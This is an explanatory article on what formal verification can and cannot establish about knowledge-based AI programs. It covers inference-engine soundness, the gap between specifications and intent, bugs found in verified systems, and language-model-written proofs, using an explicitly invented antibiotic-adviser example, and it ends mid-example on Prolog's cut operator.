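# Correctness of knowledge-based AI programs: what formal verification can and cannot establish

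## What a knowledge-based program is and what it means to call one correct

A knowledge-based program is a computer program that stores information about a subject, as explicit rules, facts or models, separately from the code that draws conclusions from it. The design came out of artificial intelligence research in the 1970s. Most people who encountered it in the 1980s did so through expert systems, which give advice that one would normally seek from a specialist, such as which infection a patient has or why an aircraft engine has lost thrust. Formal verification, which comes from another part of computer science, uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise written description requires. It is hard to apply to knowledge-based programs because they can go wrong in more than one place. The code may draw the wrong conclusions from correct rules, or the rules themselves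 may be wrong, which a proof about the code cannot detect.

(Logicians use the same phrase for a different subject, programs with explicit tests of what an agent knows, which Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, analysed in general and *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) applies to computers that must reach agreement despite faults.)

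### Knowledge kept apart from code

Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a study for the American space agency NASA, explained the design with a program that converts temperatures. The knowledge-based version contains a single declaration:

C = (F − 32) × 5/9

It is paired with a constraint solver, a general-purpose program that takes an equation and whatever values the user supplies and computes the rest. Given F = 212, the solver returns C = 100, and given C = 100, it returns F = 212. The equation doesn't specify which way to convert. The conventional version is an if-then-else routine that computes (F − 32) × 5/9 if the user wants to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, and C × 9/5 + 32 otherwise.

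Both programs give the same answers, but the relation between the two scales never appears in the routine as a statement that could be true or false. The programmer knows the relation and has turned it into separate steps for each direction. Rushby calls the knowledge in the routine implicit and the knowledge in the equation explicit.

The difference matters when the programmer makes a typing mistake, such as 23 for 32. If the mistake is in the second branch of the routine, converting 212 °F to Celsius and back gives 203 °F, and anyone who tries the round trip will see that something is wrong. If it is in the equation, 212 °F becomes 105 °C and 105 °C becomes 212 °F, so the round trip works. The program is consistent but wrong about temperature, and finding the error takes a thermometer or a physics book. However, the mistake is in one line, which a physicist who cannot program could read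 and correct.

The knowledge base is the program's store of rules, facts or models, and the inference engine is the general-purpose code that draws conclusions from it. In *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Morell (1989) compared the knowledge base to the axioms of a formal logic and the engine to the rules of inference that lead from axioms to theorems. Larger programs often have more code around the engine that decides what to work on next. "Control code" means the engine and any other code that decides which piece of knowledge the program uses, and when.

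Even a simple program can be knowledge-based. Morell's example is a computer's help system, where the knowledge base is a directory of help files, one for each command, and the engine is a small program that finds the right file and displays it. A programmer could get the same behaviour from one long list of cases with the text written into each. "Knowledge-based" therefore describes how a program is built, while "expert system" describes what it can do, and a program may be either one without being the other. Morell excludes an interpreter for a programming language combined with a program in that language, because otherwise every computer running a program would be a knowledge-based system.

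### How the engine works through its rules

A small example will serve from here on. The following antibiotic adviser is invented, and nobody should treat a patient with it. It has two rules:

- Rule 1: if the patient has a bacterial infection and no penicillin allergy is on record, recommend penicillin.
- Rule 2: if the patient has a bacterial infection and a penicillin allergy is on record, recommend erythromycin.

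Besides the rules, the knowledge base holds facts about the patient at hand.

An engine for rules like these repeats a cycle of matching, choosing and firing. It first compares the conditions of every rule with the current facts. In CLIPS, a widely used tool for building such programs that began at NASA in the 1980s, the rules whose conditions hold go onto a list that the *CLIPS User's Guide* calls the agenda. The engine then picks one rule from the agenda, following the programmer's priorities if any are set. Finally, it "fires" that rule by carrying out the actions in its "then" part. These actions may add facts that satisfy the conditions of other rules, so the engine goes back to matching. It stops when the agenda is empty.

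Take a patient with a bacterial infection and a penicillin allergy on record. Rule 2 matches and Rule 1 does not, so the agenda has one entry. The engine fires Rule 2 and adds the recommendation of erythromycin to its facts. Neither rule mentions recommendations among its conditions, so nothing new matches and the program halts. (Some engines work in the opposite direction. They start from a goal, such as whether to recommend penicillin, and look for rules that would establish it.)

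The engine did not have to choose between the rules in that example, because no patient can satisfy both at once. Now suppose an editor deletes the allergy condition from Rule 1. Both rules then match the allergic patient, and if the program stops at its first recommendation, the engine's strategy for choosing between rules determines which drug she gets. Rushby regarded this step as a main source of unpredictable behaviour. An engine's strategy can be sensitive to small differences in the form of the input, or even to irrelevant material elsewhere in the knowledge base. Two nearly identical cases can therefore produce quite different results, which a person reading the rules one by one would not foresee.

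### Correct by what standard

A specification is a precise written statement of what a program must do, against which someone can prove the program right or wrong. Intended behaviour is what the people responsible for the program want it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Verification compares a program with its specification. Validation gathers evidence that the program does what its users need. Morell points out that nobody can verify a program without documentation, but they can still validate it, for instance by using it and observing what it does.

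Verification is usually summed up as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, repeats these slogans and complains that every author in the field redefines the terms. The complaint is fair, and Lydiard's own definitions are an example. They count comparing final results with stated requirements as validation, though most engineers would call it verification. NASA's definitions are more usable: verification supplies evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that the product works as its users expect in the place where they will use it.

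Formal verification is verification by mathematical proof. Rushby, who prefers the name "mathematical verification", describes it as a demonstration that two descriptions of a program are consistent, usually the code and the specification. He avoided calling this a proof of correctness without qualification. If the specification misstates what the users want, even a faultless proof does not show that the program does what they want. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had built a general argument on this limit three years earlier.

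Two further properties belong to the inference engine alone. If Γ is the set of statements in the knowledge base and α is some conclusion, logicians write Γ ⊢ α when the engine's rules of inference can derive α from Γ. They write Γ ⊨ α when α follows from Γ, meaning that α is true in every situation where all the statements in Γ are true.

- Soundness: if Γ ⊢ α, then Γ ⊨ α. Every conclusion the engine draws follows logically from the knowledge base.
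- Completeness: if Γ ⊨ α, then Γ ⊢ α. The engine can draw every conclusion that follows.

Of the two, soundness matters more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001). An incomplete engine misses some truths, whereas an unsound one can turn perfectly true information into false conclusions. Neither property has any bearing on whether Γ is true. Give a sound engine the statement that penicillin is safe for everyone and it will reason impeccably to a dangerous prescription. It is also worth keeping the method on paper apart from the running code, since programming a logical method nearly always means changing it somewhat, and the change can destroy a property that held on paper. (Lydiard and others also call a knowledge base "complete" when it covers every situation that its users can reasonably expect. To avoid confusion, a knowledge base that fails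 in that way will here have "gaps".)

Most formal verification uses two kinds of tool, theorem provers and model checkers. A theorem prover takes a set of assumptions and a conclusion, and applies rules of deduction until it finds a proof, establishes that there is none, or runs out of time or memory. In Rushby's description, engineers verifying a program this way first use other software to reduce the question of whether the code meets its specification to a collection of formulas. The prover then searches for proofs of these formulas or checks proofs that a person has supplied. A model checker takes a model of the program, usually one with finitely many states, and a property that should hold, and examines every state the model can reach. It either confirms that the property holds throughout or returns a sequence of steps that violates it. The antibiotic adviser depends on two yes-or-no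 facts, so a model checker would have to check four kinds of patient.

### Four questions about the antibiotic adviser

Someone who asks whether the adviser is correct may be asking any of these:

1. Does the engine reason properly?
2. Do the rules agree with each other?
3. Do the rules satisfy a written requirement?
4. Is that requirement what the doctor wants?

The engine comes first because everything else relies on it. If a bug made it skip the last condition of every rule, the allergic patient would match Rule 1 and might get penicillin, yet a pharmacist could read both rules and find nothing wrong. Morell thought that only a custom-built engine might need verification, not one bought off the shelf. Rushby trusted commercial engines less because their builders often gave up strict logic for speed.

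Whether the rules agree depends on their form. Rule 1 requires that no allergy is on record and Rule 2 requires that one is, so they can never both apply, and a program can establish this without any medical information. But rules that agree can still be wrong. If we swapped the words "penicillin" and "erythromycin" in the two recommendations, the rules would still agree, but they would recommend penicillin for every patient with a recorded allergy to it. Morell illustrates this with a knowledge base that lists Joe as male and also as pregnant. The first entry is false if "Joe" stands for a woman named Josephine Doolittle, and the second is false if it stands for the football player Joe Montana. The two entries do not conflict as strings of symbols, and only someone who knows what they refer to can say which one to correct.

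A proof of correctness needs a written requirement, such as "The program shall never recommend penicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy on record." Only Rule 1 recommends penicillin, and it fires only when no penicillin allergy is on record, so the program never recommends penicillin to a patient whose record lists one. This holds for every possible patient, which no amount of testing on individual cases could establish for a program with thousands of rules. The version with the drug names swapped does not meet the requirement. The proof assumes that the engine fires rules only when their conditions hold, so any doubt about the engine applies to the proof too.

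It also establishes less than it might seem to, because a program with no rules would satisfy the requirement by never recommending anything. We would therefore want a second requirement: "The program shall recommend an antibiotic to every patient with a bacterial infection." If I stands for infection, A for an allergy on record, and P and E for the two recommendations, then the rules are that I and not-A imply P, and that I and A imply E. Every record satisfies either A or not-A, so I alone guarantees P or E, and the adviser meets the second requirement too.

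The doctor wants patients to recover without allergic reactions, but both requirements cover only what is on record. A program that meets its specification will therefore recommend penicillin for a patient whose allergy nobody wrote down. NASA acknowledges that finished systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation in this way, and it advises developers to describe early on how people will use the system and to keep talking to those people. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, distinguish needs, which concern outcomes in the world, from requirements, which concern what the system does. They hold that a requirement itself needs validating, by asking whether meeting it would lead to the outcome that people need. For the adviser, that depends on how complete the hospital's allergy records are, which can be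 checked by auditing the records but not by analyzing the program. Kannan and Salado add that a written list of needs is only a model of what people actually need, and may be inaccurate too. For example, a doctor who asked for no allergic reactions might have forgotten to mention the other drugs a patient is taking, which neither rule considers.

The adviser is unusual in having a written requirement. Rushby found that AI software generally had no specification, so its users might not notice a failure until, for example, an autopsy revealed it. Lydiard attributed most of the special difficulty of checking these systems to the same lack of a specification. Specifications are missing, Lydiard explained, because the systems take over judgements that practitioners make by skill, using criteria that nobody has spelled out. Lydiard would like the contents of a knowledge base to be entirely correct,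 but concedes that experts make mistakes and disagree, and settles for a measure of adequacy based on how often errors occur and how serious each one is.

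## What a proof of correctness shows and what it takes for granted

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked what a proof that a program meets its specification would be worth in a system that could start a nuclear war. His main example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith saw no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have revealed the problem.

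### Program, specification and model

Smith's argument starts from how people design programs. Before writing a program that gives drugs to patients, designers have to decide what to represent. They might include the patient's weight and treat the rate at which the body absorbs the drug as proportional to it, but they will leave out the patient's taste in music. Smith calls the result a model, meaning a way of conceiving the world that keeps some details and drops the rest. Designers have to drop details because nobody can reason about everything at once, but sometimes a dropped detail matters. Some traffic lights rely on metal detectors under the road, and cyclists have trouble with them because a bicycle contains too little metal. Smith also once saw a tractor that was only halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got its green light.

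Designers rarely write down their model explicitly, but they use its terms to write two descriptions, a specification and a program. The specification describes what should happen, such as a milk van calling once at every shop and driving the shortest possible total distance. The program describes how to do it, turn by turn. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. But if the designers' model of the town omits a weak bridge, both descriptions will omit it too, and the proof will still succeed.

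Such a proof therefore establishes that two descriptions agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He pointed out that model theory, a branch of logic, deals with how statements relate to a model, not with how the model relates to the world. He thought that nobody had a theory of this second relationship, and that it is where systems commonly fail.

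His smallest example is a program for factoring numbers, with this specification:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

The program tries pairs of numbers until it finds two that work, and someone proves that it meets the specification. Its author then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. That answer is within the specification, because 1 × 14 = 14. The program turns out to return 1 and C for every C. So the author changes the program and adds a condition to the specification:

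Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A ≠ 1, B ≠ 1 and A × B = C.

Given 14, the next version returns −1 and −14. Neither number is 1 and their product is 14, so the program again meets its specification but is still useless. Smith's example ends there, but it can be extended. If A and B must be whole numbers greater than 1, the only answer for 14 is 2 and 7, in either order. But 13 has no such factors, so no program can meet this specification for every C, and the author has to decide what the program should do with prime numbers.

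The proofs could all be valid despite these mistakes. The author found the mistakes by running the program and comparing its answers with what she wanted, and no proof includes that comparison. Smith still thought proofs were worth attempting. People who try to construct one have to make their model explicit, and they often notice errors like these in the process.

When a program and its specification disagree, Smith saw no more reason to trust the specification than the program, since the specification is often as complicated and just as likely to contain mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* treats the specification as the standard that determines whether a program works or malfunctions. This is compatible with Smith's view, because a definition becomes a specification only when people decide to hold a program to it, and they can change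 their minds, as the factoring program's author did. Their decision is not evidence that the specification captures what anyone intended.

### Putting the world into the proof

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, in their work on requirements in the 1990s, found a place in the proof for what Smith said was missing. Their formula is:

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a statement about the world that people want to be true. S is the specification, which covers only what the program does through its inputs and outputs. W is a set of statements about the world that hold whatever the program does. Under the formula, R must follow from W and S together.

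Applied to the antibiotic adviser, it might read as follows:

- R: nobody who is allergic to penicillin receives penicillin.
- S: the program never recommends penicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy on record.
- W1: every penicillin allergy is on record.
- W2: patients receive penicillin only if the program recommends it.

If a patient is allergic to penicillin, then by W1 the allergy is on record, so by S the program does not recommend penicillin, and by W2 the patient does not receive it. R therefore follows from W1, S and W2. But W1 is probably not true of any real hospital, and without it the derivation fails at the first step. If an audit found that the records omit 2 per cent of penicillin allergies, S and W2 would still protect the other 98 per cent of allergic patients, and the hospital would know that it had to fix its records.

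John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a similar distinction in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). He imagined a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, detects whether a plane has cleared the runway, and tells pilots to land, slow down or follow another plane. One specification relates these inputs to these outputs, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. Another requires that the planes land safely, which depends on the sensors, the radio, the obedience of the pilots and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. McCarthy called the first kind of specification illocutionary and the second perlocutionary, after the philosophers' distinction between ordering someone to do something and getting them to do it. He thought that a mathematical theory of pilots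 and aircraft could be used to prove safe landing as a theorem too. The theorem would be as trustworthy as the theory, as is usual in applied mathematics.

We can put Thule in the same form. S might be that the system raises an alarm whenever it receives a certain pattern of radar echoes. W would include that only missiles produce this pattern, and R would be that every alarm means missiles. R follows from W and S, but W was false because echoes from the moon also produced the pattern.

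If the designers had been required to write W down, someone might have asked what else reflects radar. But Smith's discussion of refrigerators suggests that there would always be more to add to W. He imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer, meanwhile, might put a running toaster inside and complain about the temperature, or object that the refrigerator doesn't work in outer space. People who sign contracts rely on common sense to rule out such cases, but a proof cannot. Any W that engineers write down therefore leaves some assumptions out. They also have to make sure that its statements do not contradict each other or S, because any statement,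 including R, can be proved from a contradiction.

### When the program contains its own account of the world

In a conventional project, W stays outside the program. Engineers use it to argue that S is enough to achieve R, and programmers write code that does what S requires. A knowledge-based program may contain part of W. The constraint solver, for example, works directly from the equation C = (F − 32) × 5/9, a statement about the world that would be true even if there were no computers. The antibiotic adviser's second rule, by contrast, is an instruction to recommend erythromycin, so it belongs with S. The medical assumption behind the rule, that people with a penicillin allergy can take erythromycin, appears nowhere in the program. Anyone proving that the advice is safe would have to add it to W.

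When W is inside the program, engineers can prove something general about the engine. Let K be the knowledge base. If the engine is sound, then K ⊨ α for every conclusion α that it draws, whatever K contains. Engineers can prove soundness once, and the proof remains valid when a physicist corrects an equation or a doctor adds a drug. But it shows only that α is true if everything in K is true. By contrast, the proof that the adviser never recommends penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy depends on the particular rules in its knowledge base, so engineers have to repeat it whenever those rules change.

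Because the knowledge base is already in a formal language, engineers may also be tempted to make the mistake of using it as their W. In the example of the temperature converter, where someone has typed 23 for 32, the program is required to return the true Celsius temperature, so the engineers need a statement in W of how the two scales relate. If they copy the equation from the knowledge base, they can prove that the program returns 105 °C for 212 °F and also that 105 °C is right. The program and the standard agree because both contain the mistyped equation, a literal case of Smith's complaint that a program and its specification share a model. To catch the error, the engineers need a W from another source, such as the measured fact that water at sea level boils at 212 °F and at 100 °C, which would make the proof fail.

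Adding some parts of W to the program would not be useful. A programmer could add "Every penicillin allergy is on record" to the adviser's knowledge base, but the engine would just treat it as another premise. A nurse could still forget to ask about allergies and leave one unrecorded.

### The objection from physical machines

Smith was concerned with the gap between a program's model and the world, and the philosopher James Fetzer saw another gap between the program and the computer it runs on. *Program Verification* (2001), a reprint of his controversial 1988 article, distinguishes algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract object, like a number, and mathematicians can prove things about it. A program, as Fetzer uses the word, is part of a physical machine and causes things to happen there. We know what physical things will do only from experience, which never gives certainty,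 so Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee how a program will perform when it runs, even in theory.

McCarthy was partly answering De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), who had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. This process is slow and fallible. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. But proofs about programs, they argued, are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so they cannot gain even that much trust. McCarthy replied that researchers in the field had expected this from the beginning and had always meant computers to check the proofs. The checking program might have bugs too, but it is a single program, and if many people use it, they can put a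 great deal of work into verifying it. This is a good answer for proofs, but it does not help with specifications, which people still have to read and argue about to find out whether they describe the right thing.

*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), a furious letter from ten researchers about Fetzer's article, accused him of attacking a position that nobody held, since no one in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about physical computers. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had done so. In 1969 Hoare had called programming an exact science, in which one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Barwise (1989) quoted this sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* while trying to calm the dispute, and a reader objected that he had left out the phrase "in any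 given environment", which Hoare had used to qualify running a program. Barwise replied that the phrase settles little, since an environment can be either a physical computer or a mathematical description of one. Hoare was clearer in another remark, which appears in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012). He wrote that after proofs of the program, its compiler and the hardware, our confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". So he did make an exception for physical failure, which is most of what Fetzer was asking for. Fetzer said he did not think verification useless, but objected to people pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee performance.

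Apart from the accusations, the two sides were fairly close. Most of the thoughtful respondents accepted that a proof concerns a mathematical description of the machine, but disputed how much this matters. According to one letter that Barwise discusses, engineers can carry the description down to individual logic gates. The remaining gap is between a physical gate and the logical function it computes, and anyone who refuses to reason across it would have to give up physics as well. Barwise added that descriptions of computers are better than most because people built the computers. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) removes some of the confusion by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device.

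Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that a proof makes testing unnecessary. Paulson asked a colleague what the developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test. They test code that is assumed correct in the proof, configurations that the proof does not cover, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They even test the verified code, to confirm that it offers other programs the functions that its designers intended. This last test checks the specification, not the reliability of the electronics, so it addresses Smith's worry rather than Fetzer's.

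### How much of the two arguments survives

Peter Ladkin, who studies failures of computer systems, thought that both men had claimed too much. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short counterexample to Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible. The specification is a statement that is true in all circumstances, such as that the program will either stop or not stop. Every program on every machine meets it, and the proof is trivial. The counterexample refutes Fetzer's claim, though meeting such a specification gives no one a reason to buy a program.

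Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) offers a more useful way to account for hardware failure. If engineers have proved that a program does P on working hardware, they can specify the whole system as "P, or the hardware has failed". A hardware failure cannot make this specification false. If the system does not do P, its owners know to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Ladkin adds that no similar method protects against a wrong requirement.

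Most of that paper is about Smith. His conclusion depends on every program resting on a model in a strong sense, an imitation that resembles its subject only in part, as a model aircraft in a wind tunnel resembles an aircraft. Ladkin denies that all programs do. A program that computes greatest common divisors deals with numbers themselves, and its requirement can be exactly right. Leaving things out does not always distort a description either, since "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions the jacket's size. If designers knew the world only through their models, they could never tell whether a model fitted. They evidently can tell, at least sometimes, so they must have some access to the facts that does not go through the model, and they could put those facts directly into the specification.

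The point about mathematical programs holds, and Smith partly concedes it. The jacket example is less convincing. Leaving out the moon would have been harmless if the designers at Thule had only been describing particular missiles. But a warning system needs a general rule that every echo of a certain kind comes from a missile, and that rule applies to echoes from the moon even if the designers never thought of them. Similarly, although designers can compare a model with any fact they think of, they had not thought of the one that set off the alarm.

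Smith's argument therefore supports only a narrower claim. When a program's subject is something other than mathematics, a proof that it meets its specification does not show that it will do what people intend. Ladkin accepts this for missile warning and for machines that dispense drugs, and remarks that nearly everyone in software engineering already did. Knowledge-based programs are mostly about non-mathematical subjects, such as infections and engine faults. Fetzer is also right that no proof rules out a broken chip, but this matters less in practice. McCarthy thought that we would be much better off if machine errors were the usual reason programs fail. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer is easy compared with modelling its users, including their beliefs, their wishes and the ways they use it that nobody anticipated.

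### Where verified software has failed

If proofs work as their defenders claim, the bugs in verified software should lie outside the parts that the proofs cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and keep them in agreement over a network. Each system had tens of thousands of lines of code and proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) passed on their summary of the consequences, which included crashed servers, wrong answers to users and verification guarantees that no longer held. Faria (2017), replying under the same title, warned that the summary could mislead on its own and quoted the study's findings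 on where the bugs were.

All 16 bugs were at the boundaries between the verified code and something else. They were in the specifications, in the "shim layer" (the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network), or in auxiliary tools such as the scripts that run the verifier and report its results. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the protocols, the procedures by which the computers coordinate, which were the main subject of the proofs. Three systems are a small sample, and the search may have missed bugs in the protocols. But the same researchers found 16 bugs elsewhere, so a lack of skill or effort is unlikely to explain why they found none there.

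The specification bugs resemble Smith's factoring example. A user who gets no reply from a server will often send the request again. IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the server would act on the request exactly once, so a server could meet the specification and still pay £100 into an account twice. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, describes the general problem that a specification may guarantee too little or too much.

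Paulson mentions a similar result for CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates C programs correctly. When researchers tested C compilers, the bugs they found in CompCert were in its unverified parts.

More recent reports concern a weaker use of formal methods, in which engineers verify a design and then write the code by hand, so the defects reported are in unverified code. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a case in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. Its protocol treats one action as a single step, but the code, for speed, performs it as several operations that run at the same time. A model checker that examines only the protocol cannot detect interference between those operations. The researchers also inspected formal specifications from MongoDB, etcd and other projects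 and found that such gaps are common. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) reports the same difficulty with Raft, a widely used protocol whose formal specification covers only the core. Antithesis is a vendor with an interest in finding bugs, but it credits formal specifications with preventing far more bugs than remain.

The antibiotic adviser would also have a shim layer, the code that turns a patient's hospital record into facts for the engine. Suppose a record fails to load and the shim reads the empty allergy field as "no allergy". Everything we proved about the rules would still hold, but a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy could still get penicillin.

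### Proofs and specifications from language models

Proofs about programs used to be too expensive for most projects, because specialists had to write them. Language models can now write many of them when given a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of a proof automatically, 44 per cent in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the author of a proof has to spell out more of the steps. Adding a description of the task in ordinary English barely changed the results. This is unsurprising, because the proof checker compares the code only with the formal specification.

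*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models could write the specification. On 189 tasks in Lean, with one attempt at each, the best model in the first round of tests wrote correct code for 61 per cent. It wrote a specification that admitted the right behaviour and excluded the wrong behaviour for 51 per cent, and a valid proof for fewer than 4 per cent. So on these tasks the specification was easier than the proof. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and progress is likely to be fastest on proofs, since a model can keep trying until the checker accepts one.

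The checker rejects a bad proof, which wastes only some computing time, but it cannot reject a bad specification. Ye and colleagues could count the bad specifications because they had reference specifications and test cases prepared by people. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, set a stricter test, requiring a proof that the model's specification was equivalent to a human-written one that the model had not seen. In ordinary use there is no such specification to compare with, including when a language model translates a written policy into rules.

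A model asked to factor numbers could therefore produce Smith's first specification, a program that returns 1 and 14, and a flawless proof that the program meets the specification. McCarthy advised using redundancy to catch specifications that miss the customer's intention. The customer could list some unacceptable answers, such as 1 and 14, and check that the specification excludes them. This would have exposed the first mistake, but it would have exposed the second only if somebody had thought of negative numbers.

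## Proving the control code correct

The main property to prove about an inference engine is soundness. Its definition does not depend on what people want, which is hard to capture in a specification. For a simple engine, the soundness proof takes only a few lines.

### The soundness theorem

One simple engine has a knowledge base K of facts and rules, and each rule has the form "if p₁ and … and pₖ, then q". The engine keeps a list of facts, starting with those in K. At each step it picks a rule whose conditions are all on the list and adds the rule's conclusion to it.

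The theorem is that K ⊨ f for every fact f the engine puts on the list. The proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. Here the invariant is that everything on the list follows from K.

- At the start, the list contains only statements from K, and these follow from K trivially.
- Suppose the invariant holds and the engine fires the rule "if p₁ and … and pₖ, then q". The conditions are on the list, so they are true in every situation where all of K is true. The rule belongs to K, so it is true in those situations too. Therefore q is true in all of them, and the invariant still holds after the engine adds q.

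Nothing in this proof depends on how the engine picks the rule. It could take the oldest rule, the newest or one at random, and a programmer could rewrite the code that chooses without affecting the proof. (If K contains a contradiction, no situation makes all of K true, so the theorem still holds but guarantees nothing.)

A real engine needs a longer proof because its rules contain variables. A rule about "any patient x with a bacterial infection" applies to Ann only after the engine replaces x with Ann, and the proof must show that the engine does this correctly wherever x appears in the rule.

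### Logic and control

Kowalski (1979), in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, turned this independence into a general account of programs. In his view, an algorithm has a logic component, the knowledge it uses to solve a problem, and a control component, the strategy for using that knowledge. The logic determines what the algorithm means, and the control affects only its efficiency. He argued that programs would more often be correct and easier to improve if programmers kept the two apart in the text. Kowalski credited Pat Hayes with the idea that computation is controlled deduction, and noted that Edgar Codd had argued for a similar division in databases.

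"Efficiency" has to cover a lot here, including whether the program ever finishes. Suppose a knowledge base contains these two statements:

- x is a sibling of y if y is a sibling of x.
- Ann is a sibling of Bob.

Prolog, the best-known programming language based on Kowalski's idea, tries statements in the order they appear. To check whether Bob is a sibling of Ann, it applies the rule and checks whether Ann is a sibling of Bob. Applying the rule again leads back to the original question, and Prolog repeats this loop until it runs out of memory. If the programmer puts the fact above the rule, Prolog returns "yes" almost at once.

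So bad control can make a program miss an answer even though the logic is sufficient to derive it. *Logic and Logic Programming* (1992) recounts that Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand each showed, around 1930, that the standard rules of deduction can prove every logically true proposition. But as long as the control code only chooses among valid inferences, a bug in it cannot add a conclusion that the knowledge does not support, though it might leave a patient without a recommendation.

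Kowalski and Maarten van Emden proved a stronger result for programs that consist only of rules like those of the simple engine, as summarised in an article on the Razor Robotics website. They showed that three definitions of such a program's meaning agree: what is true whenever the rules are true, what results from applying the rules until nothing new appears, and what can be proved from the rules.

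### An answer that depends on the firing order

The simple engine only adds facts, and its rules only require facts to be present. Many rule-based programs go further. Rule 1 of the antibiotic adviser, which recommends penicillin, fires only if *no* penicillin allergy is on record, so it requires a fact to be absent. Now suppose that a pharmacist, knowing that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, adds a rule:

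- Rule 3: if the patient has had an allergic reaction to amoxicillin, put a penicillin allergy on record.

We can leave Rule 2 aside for now. A patient arrives with a bacterial infection and a past reaction to amoxicillin, but nobody has recorded a penicillin allergy. Rules 1 and 3 both match.

- If Rule 1 fires first, the program recommends penicillin. Rule 3 then puts the allergy on record, but the recommendation stands.
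- If Rule 3 fires first, the allergy goes on record and Rule 1 no longer matches. The program never recommends penicillin.

With Rule 2 back in place, the program recommends erythromycin in either case, but if Rule 1 fired first, it recommends penicillin as well.

The simple engine's list of facts never shrinks and its rules never require a fact to be absent, so a rule that matches now will still match later. If the engine runs until no rule can add a new fact, it ends with the same list whatever order it applies the rules in. That is no longer guaranteed if a rule requires a fact to be absent, or if a rule deletes or overwrites facts.

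Programmers usually deal with this by giving Rule 3 a higher priority than Rule 1. That works, but the priority is now part of what the program means. Someone who changes it to make the program faster could put an allergic patient at risk, and a proof about the adviser has to take the priorities into account.

Rushby wanted engines to have a testing mode that would explore every successful path instead of stopping at the first. Commercial engines in 1988 had no such mode. As a weaker substitute, he suggested running each test under every strategy the engine offered and investigating any test that gave more than one outcome, to decide whether all its outcomes were acceptable.

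### Shortcuts in Prolog

Prolog can violate soundness even when every condition is positive. To apply a statement, it makes two expressions equal by filling in their variables. Before it fills in a variable Y with an expression, it should check that Y does not occur inside that expression, because no finite expression contains itself. Most versions skip this "occurs check" by default to save time.

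Take a knowledge base with one statement, that every number is less than its successor:

less(X, s(X)).

A Prolog knowledge base might contain the fact less(X, s(X)), which means that every number X is less than its successor, s(X). The question of whether any number is less than itself is written less(Y, Y). To answer it, the engine puts Y in place of X and must then make Y equal to s(Y). With the occurs check, this fails because Y appears inside s(Y), and the answer is "no". Without it, the engine accepts Y = s(Y) and answers "yes". That conclusion is false and doesn't follow from the knowledge base, so the engine is unsound. The error is in how the engine fills in variables, a step that a proof about the method on paper would have assumed to be correct.

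Prolog's "cut" causes a different problem. The cut is an operator, written as an exclamation mark, that tells the engine to stop looking for alternatives. A programmer might use it to write the adviser like this, where ":-" means "if":

drug(P, erythromycin) :- infection(P), allergy(P), !.

drug(P, penicillin) :- infection(P).

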